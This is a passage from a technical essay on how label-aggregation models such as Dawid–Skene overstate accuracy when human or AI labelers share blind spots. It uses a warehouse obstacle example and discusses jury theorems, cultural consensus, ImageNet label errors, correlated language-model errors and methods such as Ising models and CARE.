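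When labelers share a blind spot, a latent class model can be expected to overstate their accuracy. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) presents a result due to Uebersax (1988). Suppose the labels depend on the true state only through the latent class, and each labeler's estimated miss and false-alarm rates sum to at most 1. Then the true rates are at least as high as the estimated ones.

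To prove this for misses, split the frames that contain an obstacle into those in the latent class "obstacle" and those in the latent class "empty". The labeler says "empty" on the first group at the estimated miss rate. On the second group, the labeler says "empty" at 1 minus the estimated false-alarm rate, which by assumption is no lower than the estimated miss rate. The true miss rate is a weighted average of these two rates, so it can't be below the estimated one. In the warehouse, 80% of the obstacle frames are in the first group and 20% in the second, so the true miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%.

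Spencer's other example is a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau. They asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three different wordings, then looked up who had received a D or an F. On two of the questions, about a quarter of those with such a grade failed to report it. The model, fitted to the answers alone, estimated 2% for one question and 1% for the other. Graduates who had forgotten a bad grade, or preferred not to mention it, would probably leave it out of all three answers, so the latent class would be closer to "admits to a bad grade" than to "received a bad grade".

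The theorem bounds the rates in only one direction and does not give the size of the gap. Spencer found one false-alarm rate in the survey that the model slightly overestimated (3.2% against 2.9%). This could be due to chance, or the model's assumptions may not have quite held.

### When errors may depend on each other in any way

If the labels are not independent given the true state, we can drop that assumption, but then the labels alone determine nothing about how common obstacles are. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) for language models that label items as belonging to a category or not. Their proof allows the models' errors to depend on one another in any way, which is a reasonable precaution because language models share so much of their training data.

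Let P(*y*) be the observed probability of the label pattern *y*, and pick any number *θ* from 0 to 1 as the proportion of items in the category. Suppose that each pattern occurs with probability P(*y*) both inside the category and outside it. The model then predicts

(1 − *θ*) P(*y*) + *θ* P(*y*) = P(*y*),

so every value of *θ* fits perfectly.

Chen and her co-authors present this as an old observation about mixtures applied to a new case. It also limits how informative error bars can be. If a procedure always returns an interval, and that interval contains the true proportion at least 95% of the time whatever the dependence, then it must return the full interval from 0 to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

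This solution implies that the labelers are worthless, which nobody believes, but Chen and colleagues show that some natural ways of ruling it out fail. For instance, requiring that items in the category get at least as many positive labels on average as the others doesn't exclude it, because equal averages are allowed. Requiring a difference of some unspecified size doesn't narrow the range either, because the difference can be arbitrarily small. Outside information about how accurate the labelers are does narrow it.

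The warehouse also has less extreme solutions, in which labelers still beat chance. All four explanations below predict exactly the same labels.

| What the frames contain | Frames with an obstacle | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is as it looks | 160 | 95% | 5% |
| 40 of the empty-looking frames have an obstacle | 200 | 77% | 5% |
| 40 of the obstacle-looking frames show only shadows | 120 | 95% | 9% |
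| Half of the empty-looking frames have an obstacle | 580 | 30% | 5% |

Only the first has independent errors given the true state, and that is the sole reason Dawid–Skene returns it.

Statisticians usually choose an assumption between full independence and no restriction at all. For example, they might assume that the severity of a patient's disease affects every test, or that some cases are so clear that no test misses them. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) examined how much the results depend on that choice. According to Subtil and colleagues, it found that models with different dependence structures can fit the data equally well yet give different accuracy estimates. Pepe and Janes describe the estimates obtained from the same data as very varied.

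Adding more tests is of limited help. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. The warehouse example is the extreme case, because its first two explanations would produce identical labels with any number of labelers.

Settling the matter requires some other kind of knowledge. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that analysts specify the dependence in advance, using what they know about how the tests work. This is sensible advice for two tests that measure the same substance in the blood. It is harder to follow for labelers, because to specify the right dependence, a team must already know that people can't see grey sheeting on concrete,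 and a team that knew this could just check those frames.

### Juries that share one body of evidence

The jurors Dietrich and List describe are in the same position as these labelers, because their votes are independent given the evidence but not given the defendant's guilt or innocence.

If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. Under the classical assumption, the ten mistakes should not change your prediction of the eleventh vote.

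Dietrich and List also work out how much a verdict can prove. Let *r* be the chance of guilt before the trial, *p*₁ the chance that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and *p*₀ the chance that it points to innocence if the defendant is innocent. As the jury grows, the probability of guilt after a unanimous acquittal approaches

1 / (1 + ((1 − *r*)/*r*) × (*p*₀/(1 − *p*₁))).

The result does not depend on how well the jurors read the evidence, provided they do better than chance. For the warehouse, *r* = 0.2, *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₀ = 1, which gives 1/21, the 4.8% that adding labelers could not reduce.

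A court that convicts only above a fixed probability of guilt may therefore be unable to convict at all. If the best possible reading of the evidence doesn't reach the threshold, a unanimous vote by ten million jurors doesn't either. A robot might similarly cross a stretch of floor only if the chance of an obstacle is below 1 in 1,000. By Dawid–Skene's estimates, two "empty" labels meet this threshold, but in fact no number of them would.

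Spencer points out that "the correct verdict" can also mean two things. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution has not proved it, an acquittal is legally correct but factually wrong. A label model fitted to the votes of judges and juries could recover either the legally correct verdict or the factually correct one, and we can't tell from the votes which it recovered.

### Shared culture as the latent class

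Anthropologists adopted nearly the same mathematics, but their goal is to recover a shared belief. An ethnographer who asks people about their culture doesn't know the culturally correct answers or which informants to trust. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) estimates both from the pattern of agreement among informants.

In their model, informant *i* knows the answer to any question with probability *D*ᵢ, called the informant's competence, and otherwise guesses among *L* options. Two informants then give the same answer with probability

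*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*.

The observed rates of agreement between pairs of informants give the products *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ, and with three or more informants these give the individual competences. A warehouse labeler who is right about a frame's appearance 95% of the time has a competence of 0.9. Bayes' rule then combines the informants' answers, giving more weight to the more competent ones. This is very close to Dawid–Skene, with the same independence assumption, but it uses one number per informant instead of a full confusion matrix.

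Romney and his co-authors assume that all informants share one hidden answer key, which they describe as the cultural reality. They wanted to know what a group holds to be true, so a belief that everyone shares is correct by definition.

Romney and colleagues first tried the method on 40 general-knowledge questions, which 41 students answered true or false. Their estimates of the students' competences, made without the answer key, correlated closely (0.93) with estimates based on the real answers. They also recovered the right answer to 39 of the questions. The exception was the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students wrongly accepted. They comment that one can never guard completely against such errors.

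A study of beliefs about illness in Guatemala shows the same thing. In it, 24 informants sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. The model classified every disease with a confidence above 99.99%, including polio, which it labeled non-contagious because 17 of the 24 informants did. An informant of average competence in this group was right about the shared belief 91% of the time, and under the model, a ten-vote margin among such informants gives odds of about ten billion to one. Polio is contagious, so a public health office that treated the answer key as medical fact would be almost certain of a falsehood, though the model's confidence may be fair as a finding about what these people believed.

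The anthropologists also had a test of fit. If one body of shared knowledge explains the agreement, a single factor should account for most of the variation in how often pairs of informants agree. For contagion, the largest factor accounted for 69% and the next for 8%, so the data passed. The informants had also sorted the diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicines, as a folk theory prescribes. The two largest factors for that task accounted for 23% and 20%, and the researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent set of beliefs about it. The test can therefore detect that a belief isn't shared, but it didn't catch the mistake about polio because so many informants shared it.

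### When overlapping errors do limited harm

Real labelers seldom miss exactly the same things, so partial overlap may matter much less than a complete blind spot. Older work on juries gives this argument some support. Dietrich and List note that when some jurors follow an opinion leader or belong to a common school of thought, larger juries still approach certainty of a correct verdict, only more slowly, provided the votes are not too highly correlated. Larger juries still help in this case because each vote keeps its own connection to the facts.

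The reply is correct when most labelers are more likely to be right than wrong on every kind of case. Suppose the sheeting is merely hard to see, and each labeler independently detects it 70% of the time. The labelers' errors are still correlated, but the covariance among frames with an obstacle falls from 0.13 to 0.01. A majority of five labelers finds about 33 of the 40 difficult obstacles, and a majority of 25 finds 39. The expected number of frames with an obstacle that all five labelers call empty falls from 31 to 0.1.

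The model fails when only one labeler can detect the hidden obstacles. Suppose one of the five can read the second sensor, and so detects 95% of all 200 obstacles with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Whether a frame appears to contain an obstacle still fits the labels perfectly as the latent class, because the other four say "obstacle" on empty-looking frames only by accident. The model therefore counts this labeler's 38 correct detections of hidden obstacles as false alarms. It estimates the labeler's false-alarm rate at 9.3%, against 5% for the others, and rates the most accurate labeler as the worst. When only this labeler says "obstacle", the model estimates the probability of an obstacle at about 15 in a million, while the actual frequency is 49%.

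If there were a second informed labeler, the two would agree on hidden obstacles more often than the estimated rates predict. With five labelers and enough frames, a test of independence could detect this extra agreement, and a model with a second hidden cause might then use it.

Overlap also does little harm when labelers miss very little. If each detects 99% of obstacles, a blind spot they all share can contain at most 1%. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) support this with simulations of medical tests in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*. When tests had high detection rates, a model could perform well even if it recovered the correlations between them poorly. But the independence model did badly under most of the dependence structures they simulated, and they regard its central assumption as rarely if ever valid in clinical practice.

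The true detection rate limits how large a shared blind spot can be, but it can't be determined from the labels. In the warehouse, the rate estimated from the labels is 95%, which would allow a blind spot of at most 5% of obstacles, whereas the actual blind spot contains 20%.

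## How often labelers make the same mistake

The warehouse example was built so that 20% of the obstacles are in the blind spot. The figure is hard to measure for real labelers, because counting their shared mistakes requires a source of truth free of those mistakes. Someone has to run a biopsy, trace a photograph to the person who took it, or plant an object in the picture beforehand. Published rates therefore cover only the blind spots that someone found. In Raykar and colleagues' data, biopsies revealed cancers that radiologists had jointly rated benign, but a lesion that nobody noticed would have been neither rated nor biopsied.

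Rechecking the labels people disagree on doesn't help much. If five people label the warehouse frames and a supervisor rechecks every frame they disagree on, 31 of the 40 hidden obstacles are never reviewed. For the other nine, the supervisor also sees empty floor in the picture and confirms the mistake.

### What agreement measures

Labeling teams often report agreement between labelers as a sign of quality. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

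κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two labelers give the same label, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Two warehouse labelers agree on 90.5% of frames. Each labels 19.4% of frames "obstacle", so they would agree on 68.7% by chance, which makes kappa 0.70. Kappa is also 0.70 in the second warehouse, where the 40 doubtful frames show bare floor, although labelers there are right 95% of the time instead of 91.4%. If the labelers in the first warehouse stopped making slips, kappa would rise to 1, but they would still miss all 40 obstacles.

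Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa as the probability that one labeler copies another's answer, assuming the labeler otherwise answers at random with the same overall frequencies. This probability doesn't depend on whether the copied answers are right.

A variant called error consistency does measure shared mistakes. It applies the same formula to whether each labeler is right, so *p*ₒ becomes the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency is 0.40 in the first warehouse and 0 in the second, where the only errors are independent slips. But it requires an answer key, and its accuracy depends on the key's accuracy. If experts make the key from the same camera pictures, error consistency is 0 in the first warehouse too.

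Even with a good answer key, the number should be interpreted carefully. Klein and colleagues show that it can't be high when two labelers differ a lot in accuracy, and is always 0 if exactly one of them is perfect. It is also noisy. In their simulations with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference that earlier work had found between people and machines.

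### Radiologists and the gorilla

In an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), 24 experienced radiologists searched five lung CT scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. According to the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report it, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

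So the view contained the information, and the error arose when readers formed their beliefs from it. Adding readers would have helped little. If each has a five-in-six chance of missing the gorilla, all five readers on a panel will miss it 40% of the time, and a majority will notice it less than 4% of the time.

The experiment shows that nearly everyone can miss the same large object, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. The radiologists were also looking for nodules, so missing the gorilla was not an error in their assigned task. A labeler drawing boxes around cars could also overlook a crate on the road, but nobody has shown that this happens at a similar rate. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such failures, found five papers on radiology, some of which used findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass.

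Hiring experts may not solve the problem. In the original experiment, the radiologists did slightly better than the novices, none of whom noticed the gorilla. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a follow-up study, reports that expertise can make this kind of blindness worse.

### Wrong labels in ImageNet

The most thorough checks of perception labels concern ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used since 2012 to train and compare image classifiers. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 images in its validation set, which is reserved for testing, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an earlier check that used a different method and put the figure at about 20%.

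Collecting more labels would not remove the cause of many of these errors. The original label often came from the search query that retrieved the photograph, whatever the picture showed. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, for closely related categories, one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels.

One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder. The two species evolved similar bodies separately and look nearly identical to non-experts. The annotators confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, but few images can be traced this way. For most of the others, the annotators relied on a more careful look at the same picture. They are not experts on animals and all come from Europe, so the 12% leaves out any mistake they shared with the original labelers.

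Careful reviewers also disagree about which labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabeling with an earlier one, in which people accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed. The two relabelings agreed on whether the original label was right for 86% of images. Because most labels are right, the error rates that Guo reports, 11.1% and 15.7%, would produce about 77% agreement by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.40.

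### Splitting error into parts

Chew and colleagues divide error into parts due to the item, the labeler and the moment, using a framework borrowed from surveys and psychological testing. The framework adds up the parts and converts the sum into a probability of error. It includes a further term for personal interpretation where people can reasonably hold different standards.

In one trial, where people judged whether one sentence implied another, error rates varied more between sentence pairs than between labelers. A pair one standard deviation harder than average had about twice the odds of an error, while a labeler one standard deviation more error-prone than average had about 35% higher odds. Nobody labeled the same pair twice, so the researchers treated two ways of scoring the same label as if they were two labeling occasions. Their estimate of momentary noise is therefore weak evidence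 about the effects of fatigue or distraction.

The results changed when the researchers defined an error as a label whose explanation the same person rejected two months later. Differences between items then almost disappeared, and a labeler one standard deviation above average had more than three times the odds of an error. In a third analysis, based on which explanations each person accepted, some pairs of people consistently understood each other better than other pairs did. The researchers concluded that much of the disagreement came from stable differences in interpretation. This is plausible for sentences, but there is less room for interpretation in judging whether a crate is in the aisle.

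A mistake that labelers share belongs in the item term, but the first analysis can't reveal it because that analysis treats the consensus as correct. The second analysis could catch it only if people later recognised it from the same two sentences. The framework is good at distinguishing confusing items from unreliable people, but it would need correct labels from an outside source to measure shared mistakes.

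### AI labelers that fail together

Language models have answered thousands of multiple-choice questions with published answer keys, which makes their shared mistakes much easier to count. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Data | Both gave the same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
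|---|---|---|
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |

Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same developer or had the same basic design. But using models from different developers doesn't guarantee that their mistakes are independent. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

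They also found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so Goel and colleagues designed a statistic that counts only matching answers as agreement and uses the probabilities a model gives to each option. It has the same form as kappa, but its chance level comes from the two models' accuracies. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and similarity rose with accuracy. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and if the trend has continued, current models share more of their mistakes than those did.

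Part of this trend may come from wrong answer keys. Where a key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer and be counted as making the same mistake. This effect can be large for images. In Guo's study, all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels were marked wrong on 1,892 of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Among those for which relabeling gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so a classifier might have named one of the others.

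Only 204 of the photographs, about 0.4% of the validation set, had a correct label and a single labeled object that no classifier could name. This is the closest thing to a measured blind spot for AI image labelers. But the count leaves out pictures with several objects, and it doesn't show whether the classifiers gave the same wrong answer.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined whether 37 language models chose the same wrong answers on the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all of them missed. If the models had guessed among the wrong options, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. Across the questions, the actual share ranged fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%. By Guo's reasoning, the answer keys most need checking on questions where nearly all the models agreed.

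A majority vote can fail even when some labelers are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. But when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that when labelers share errors like this, a label model that assumes independence can return the wrong label with high confidence.

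Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. It also lowered the scores of better models, which lost marks for correct answers to questions the grader had got wrong. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% against 41%.

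These results are for text, and image labels may behave differently. There is less direct evidence on AI checkers of images. Guo had one person label a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, without seeing the existing labels. By that person's labels, 10% of the existing ones were wrong. Two vision–language models, which process both images and text, together flagged only 4% of the labels and missed most of these errors.

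### Do people and models make different mistakes?

If people and models fail on different pictures, a panel that includes both should catch more errors than either group alone. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the two on distorted photographs from earlier research, including blurred and faded ones. For almost every model, one person's mistakes predicted another person's better than they predicted the model's. Vision–language models came closest to the human pattern, but none matched it.

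Klein and colleagues reanalysed data on 52 networks and confirmed that people are more consistent with each other than with machines, although many differences between individual networks could be noise. They also point out that people tend to have similar accuracies, which allows higher error consistency. Some of the gap between people and machines may therefore come from the way the statistic is calculated.

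Xu and colleagues also found that people and models make some of the same mistakes. A mild distortion can hide the right answer while suggesting a particular wrong one, which they call a "false lead", and some of these fooled both people and models. With stronger distortions, people's mistakes varied more from person to person. If the same is true of road scenes, which the study didn't include, light fog would be more likely than dense fog to lead labelers to the same wrong label.

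Models may share human mistakes because they learned from human labels, but similar mistakes can also come from the pictures. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) examined a network that had learned its visual features without labels. The pairs of classes it confused were largely the pairs that people confuse, with a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. The study compared whole classes, so the network and the people could still have made mistakes on different pictures.

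Guo's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model repeats a human mistake on the same picture. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, disagrees with the ImageNet label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of the labels it disagrees with are wrong. Overall, 11.1% of labels are wrong, so the classifier disagrees with about 63% of the wrong labels and repeats the other 37%. With 1,000 classes to choose from, it would almost never repeat a wrong label by chance.

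The classifier may repeat these mistakes without having inherited them. Some of the pictures contain no object from any ImageNet class, so it may pick the same nearest match that a person would. Either way, a model used to check labels would find most of these errors but miss more than a third, and 72% of the labels it flags are correct.

Volkov and colleagues report similar results with a stronger model and trained annotators. The annotators reconsidered difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half of these cases they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own, and in the rest they kept their original label. This is good evidence for combining people and models, and the researchers concluded that the two together do better than either alone. But the annotators were the final judges, and the test covered only images on which they and the model had disagreed.

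Showing annotators suggestions from models can also make human and model mistakes more alike. The ImageNet annotators could see boxes and classes suggested by models as they worked, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced the annotators' decisions. Such suggestions did influence annotators in the projects that Saeeda and colleagues studied. Collecting the human labels first would keep them independent of the models' output, but annotators would lose help in spotting objects they might overlook.

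Goel and colleagues also found that stronger language models trained on the answers of weaker ones improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training. This relationship was much weaker, but still present, after they controlled for the gap in accuracy between the two models.

A mixed panel is therefore worth having, but it may contain fewer independent opinions than members. If the people share one set of mistakes and the models share another, the panel has only two independent groups, and the identifiability results for label models require three. It also matters where the models come from. In the warehouse, using a perception model trained on the labels as a sixth labeler would only add another vote for the same mistake.

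## Modelling the shared error itself

Dawid–Skene treats labelers' mistakes as independent, so it counts shared errors as accuracy. Newer methods try to model shared errors explicitly. The least demanding only allow labelers' answers to be correlated, while the most ambitious model what a person would believe after seeing a given picture.

### Correlated answers

An Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets, has a number for each pair of labelers that expresses how strongly their answers pull together. Balasubramanian and colleagues fit such a model to the labels within each class. Let *J*ⱼ be 1 if labeler *j* says "yes" and 0 if they say "no". For items of class *y*,

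P(labels | *y*) ∝ exp(Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ).

The number *h*ⱼ sets how readily labeler *j* says "yes" to items of that class, and a positive *W*ⱼₖ makes it more likely that *j* and *k* both say "yes". If every *W* is zero, the labelers err independently and the model reduces to Dawid–Skene.

Ignoring the pairwise numbers can lead to the opposite of the right answer. In a constructed example, three language models judge a set of items, and the correct answer is "yes" for half the items and "no" for the other half.

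| Correct answer | Model 1 says "yes" | Model 2 says "yes" | Model 3 says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 91.5% | 2.8% | 98.0% |
| yes | 28.0% | 38.3% | 25.5% |

Models 1 and 3 are worse than chance and usually agree with each other, while model 2 tends to disagree with both. Suppose model 1 outputs "no" and the other two output "yes". If you assume independence, model 1's answer multiplies the odds of "yes" by 8.5, model 2's multiplies them by 14, and model 3's divides them by about 4, which gives a probability of 97%. The correct probability is 4%. Once you know model 3's answer, model 1's adds almost no information, and model 2's "yes" makes "yes" less likely. Both calculations use the same, correct individual rates, so the difference comes entirely from the correlations.

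The overall effect is smaller than this example suggests, because that pattern of answers occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight patterns, assuming independence gives the wrong answer for 16.2% of items, compared with 13.8% for the correct model.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the damage from assuming independence can persist however many labelers there are. In their simplest case, every labeler says "yes" half the time whatever the class, so a single labeler's answer carries no information about the class. But nearly all labelers agree with each other on items of one class and split on items of the other. A rule that uses only the size of the majority, not which answer won, therefore approaches perfect accuracy as the panel grows, while a model that assumes independence gets no information from the votes.

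They tested two versions on real data, using six language models as labelers. The simpler version uses the same pairwise numbers for both classes, which makes it a weighted vote with corrected weights. The fuller version lets the numbers differ between classes, so particular pairs of answers can count as evidence.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, errors independent | Ising, shared correlations | Ising, separate correlations |
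|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a news summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

EM produced substantial gains without using any correct answers. The summaries provide the most useful evidence about truth, because someone had deliberately put factual errors into about half of them. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the human annotators had called it toxic, so a better score on the comments means closer agreement with people.

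With three labelers, the fuller version has 13 unknowns and only seven free proportions to estimate them from, while with six it has 43 unknowns and 63 proportions. The extra flexibility wouldn't help in the warehouse anyway. Labelers there err independently given how a frame looks, so the usual wrong answer of 160 obstacles fits perfectly with every pairwise number at zero.

### A second hidden cause

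Correlations show how labelers' errors are related but not why. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause when the labelers are language models that score other models' answers. These judges may all reward length or a confident style, regardless of quality. CARE therefore assumes that scores depend on a hidden true quality and on one or more hidden confounders, which are other influences that several judges share.

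It starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, called the precision matrix. If two judges' scores are unrelated once you know everyone else's, their entry in this matrix is zero (when the scores follow a joint normal distribution). Hidden causes fill in entries that would otherwise be zero, and they do so in a regular way:

Θ = *S* − *L*.

Here Θ is the precision matrix. *S* holds the direct links between judges and should be mostly zeros. *L* holds the contribution of the hidden causes, and its rank is at most the number of those causes. CARE estimates *S* and *L* by fitting Θ with penalties on large entries in *S* and high rank in *L*. The eigenvectors of *L* show how strongly each judge responds to each hidden cause.

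In general the factors are ambiguous, because you can mix them without changing *L*, much as the matrix *Q* could mix a classifier's outputs. Zhao and colleagues prove that the factors are unique, except for their order and signs, if they are independent of each other, differ in strength, and have orthogonal links to the judges. Two factors' links are orthogonal if multiplying each judge's responses to the two factors and adding the products across judges gives zero.

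This orthogonality condition is hard to satisfy in the situation CARE was designed for, where judges respond to both quality and length. If every judge rewards quality and none penalises length, the product of a judge's two responses is never negative, so the products sum to zero only if no judge responds to both. A further theorem shows that small departures from orthogonality do limited harm. For larger departures, the paper suggests subtracting the other factors from the quality factor. In a simulation, this helped when the factors overlapped and hurt slightly when they did not.

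CARE-Tensor, a version for discrete answers, uses the direct links in *S* to sort judges into three groups that should be independent given both quality and the confounder. It then splits a three-way table into one piece for each combination of quality and confounder values, as in the tensor decompositions behind Kruskal's theorem.

The researchers tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. It had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical scores, between 3% and 25% below the next best method. The abstract's figure of 26.8% compares CARE with majority voting on one dataset, where the gap between CARE and a plain average of the scores was 9%. On five of the other six datasets, one of the two versions of CARE came first. But the choice of version matters. On one set of human preferences, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time and the eigenvector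 version 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for majority voting.

Two details limit what these results show about truth. Most of the answer keys are human ratings, so the results mostly show that CARE came closer to what people think. The researchers also chose CARE's settings using known ratings for 15% of each dataset, although the method is meant to work without any.

Tests with a planted error are more informative. Adding emojis or other decoration to answers without changing their content moved CARE's scores by 0.38 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.51 for a plain average. In another test, the judges had to mark worthless replies, such as the words "Thought process:", as correct or incorrect. A majority of the judges accepted this reply 67% of the time, which is a shared blind spot, while CARE-Tensor never accepted it. For the single word "Solution", the rates were 56% and 37%. But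 every reply in this test was wrong, so a method that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

### Which factor is the truth?

After separating the factors, CARE still has to identify which one is quality. By default it selects the strongest, on the assumption that quality should affect all judges while confounders are weaker or affect only some. In all four real scoring datasets where CARE found more than one factor, the strongest one predicted the human ratings best.

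The default also passed a test with a known confounder. The researchers added two crude programs to a panel of ten language models and two people, one scoring answers by length and the other by whether they contained certain words. CARE put the length program in a separate factor with one small language model that apparently also gave long answers higher scores. Neither person contributed much to that factor. Both contributed to the "quality" factor, but less than half as strongly as the three language models that dominated it. Individual human ratings may be noisier, or the factor may partly reflect what language models have in common.

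The paper also includes a simulation in which the default fails. Of the 12 measurements from each group of judges, eight depended only on the confounder, three only on quality, and one on both. As the confounder grew stronger, the eigenvector version's accuracy fell towards chance because quality was no longer the strongest factor. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct grouping of judges and used some known answers to identify the quality factor.

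In the warehouse, the strongest shared factor is how a frame looks. CARE, like Dawid–Skene, would treat this factor as the truth because it explains why the labelers agree. The paper also offers two other ways to choose the factor. One selects a factor that affects many judges about equally, which would also favour a belief that everyone shares over a fact that only a few can detect. The other uses items with known human ratings as anchors, so its accuracy depends on those ratings.

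### Recorded causes

Sometimes the cause of a shared error is on record, such as a dark image that confuses everyone. Egami and Shin, who let error rates vary with such features, replace the usual assumption of independent errors with

*X*⁽¹⁾ ⊥ *X*⁽²⁾ ⊥ … ⊥ *X*⁽ᴶ⁾ | *X*\*, *D*,

which says that the labels are independent once you fix both the true label *X*\* and the recorded features *D*. Besides properties of the item, the features can include the circumstances of the labeling, such as the wording of the prompt or how long the labeler took. For difficulty, Egami and Shin suggest measuring how much a separate set of models disagrees about the item. They also recommend drawing prompts at random and including people who have not seen the models' answers.

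The aim is to get averages and regression coefficients right rather than the label of each item. If a labeler has a false-alarm rate *a* and a detection rate *a* + *d* for items with given features, the method replaces the label (1 or 0) with

*M* = (label − *a*) / *d*.

For a warehouse labeler with *a* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.9, "obstacle" counts as 1.06 and "empty" as −0.06. These values average to 1 on frames with a visible obstacle and 0 on frames that look empty, so the labeler's errors cancel out on average when the values are summed.

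Because *a* and *d* are estimates, the method combines labelers in a way that is insensitive to small errors in them. It takes three times the average product of two labelers' values and subtracts twice the average product of three. Suppose each value averages 1 + *e* on frames with an obstacle, where it should average 1. The combination then averages

3(1 + *e*)² − 2(1 + *e*)³ = 1 − 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

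The terms proportional to *e* cancel, so a 10% error in each value becomes an error of about 3% in the result. This depends on the labelers being independent given the features.

Features help when they mark cases that are harder to detect but not impossible. If labelers detect grey sheeting 70% of the time on grey concrete and other obstacles 95% of the time, recording the floor's colour explains why they miss the same frames. Three labelers are then enough to estimate both rates. But in the original warehouse, labelers can't detect the sheeting at all, so *d* is zero on those frames and the formula for *M* divides by zero. Egami and Shin rule this case out by assuming that *d* stays away from zero for every combination of features. Without the feature, the calculation still returns a total, of 160 obstacles.

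### Three informed labelers

Labelers give the same responses to hidden obstacles and empty floor. No model of the labels can separate the two unless some labeler responds to them differently, however many factors or correlations the model has.

Suppose that some labelers notice half of the hidden obstacles, and that there are enough ordinary labelers to establish which 840 frames look empty. One informed labeler isn't enough, because a label model treats their extra detections as false alarms. With two, a test can detect that they agree more often than independent labelers would, but it can't establish why. Two labelers' answers don't determine the class frequency and error rates, and the ordinary labelers' mistakes on these frames don't help.

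With three informed labelers who err independently, the covariance calculation for three labelers works again, this time within the frames that look empty. It gives 40 frames in one class and 800 in the other, along with the informed labelers' rates. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Informed labelers who say "obstacle" | Frames that look empty | Of these, with an obstacle | Probability of an obstacle |
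|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 691 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 123 | 15 | 12% |
| 2 | 21 | 15 | 72% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 98% |

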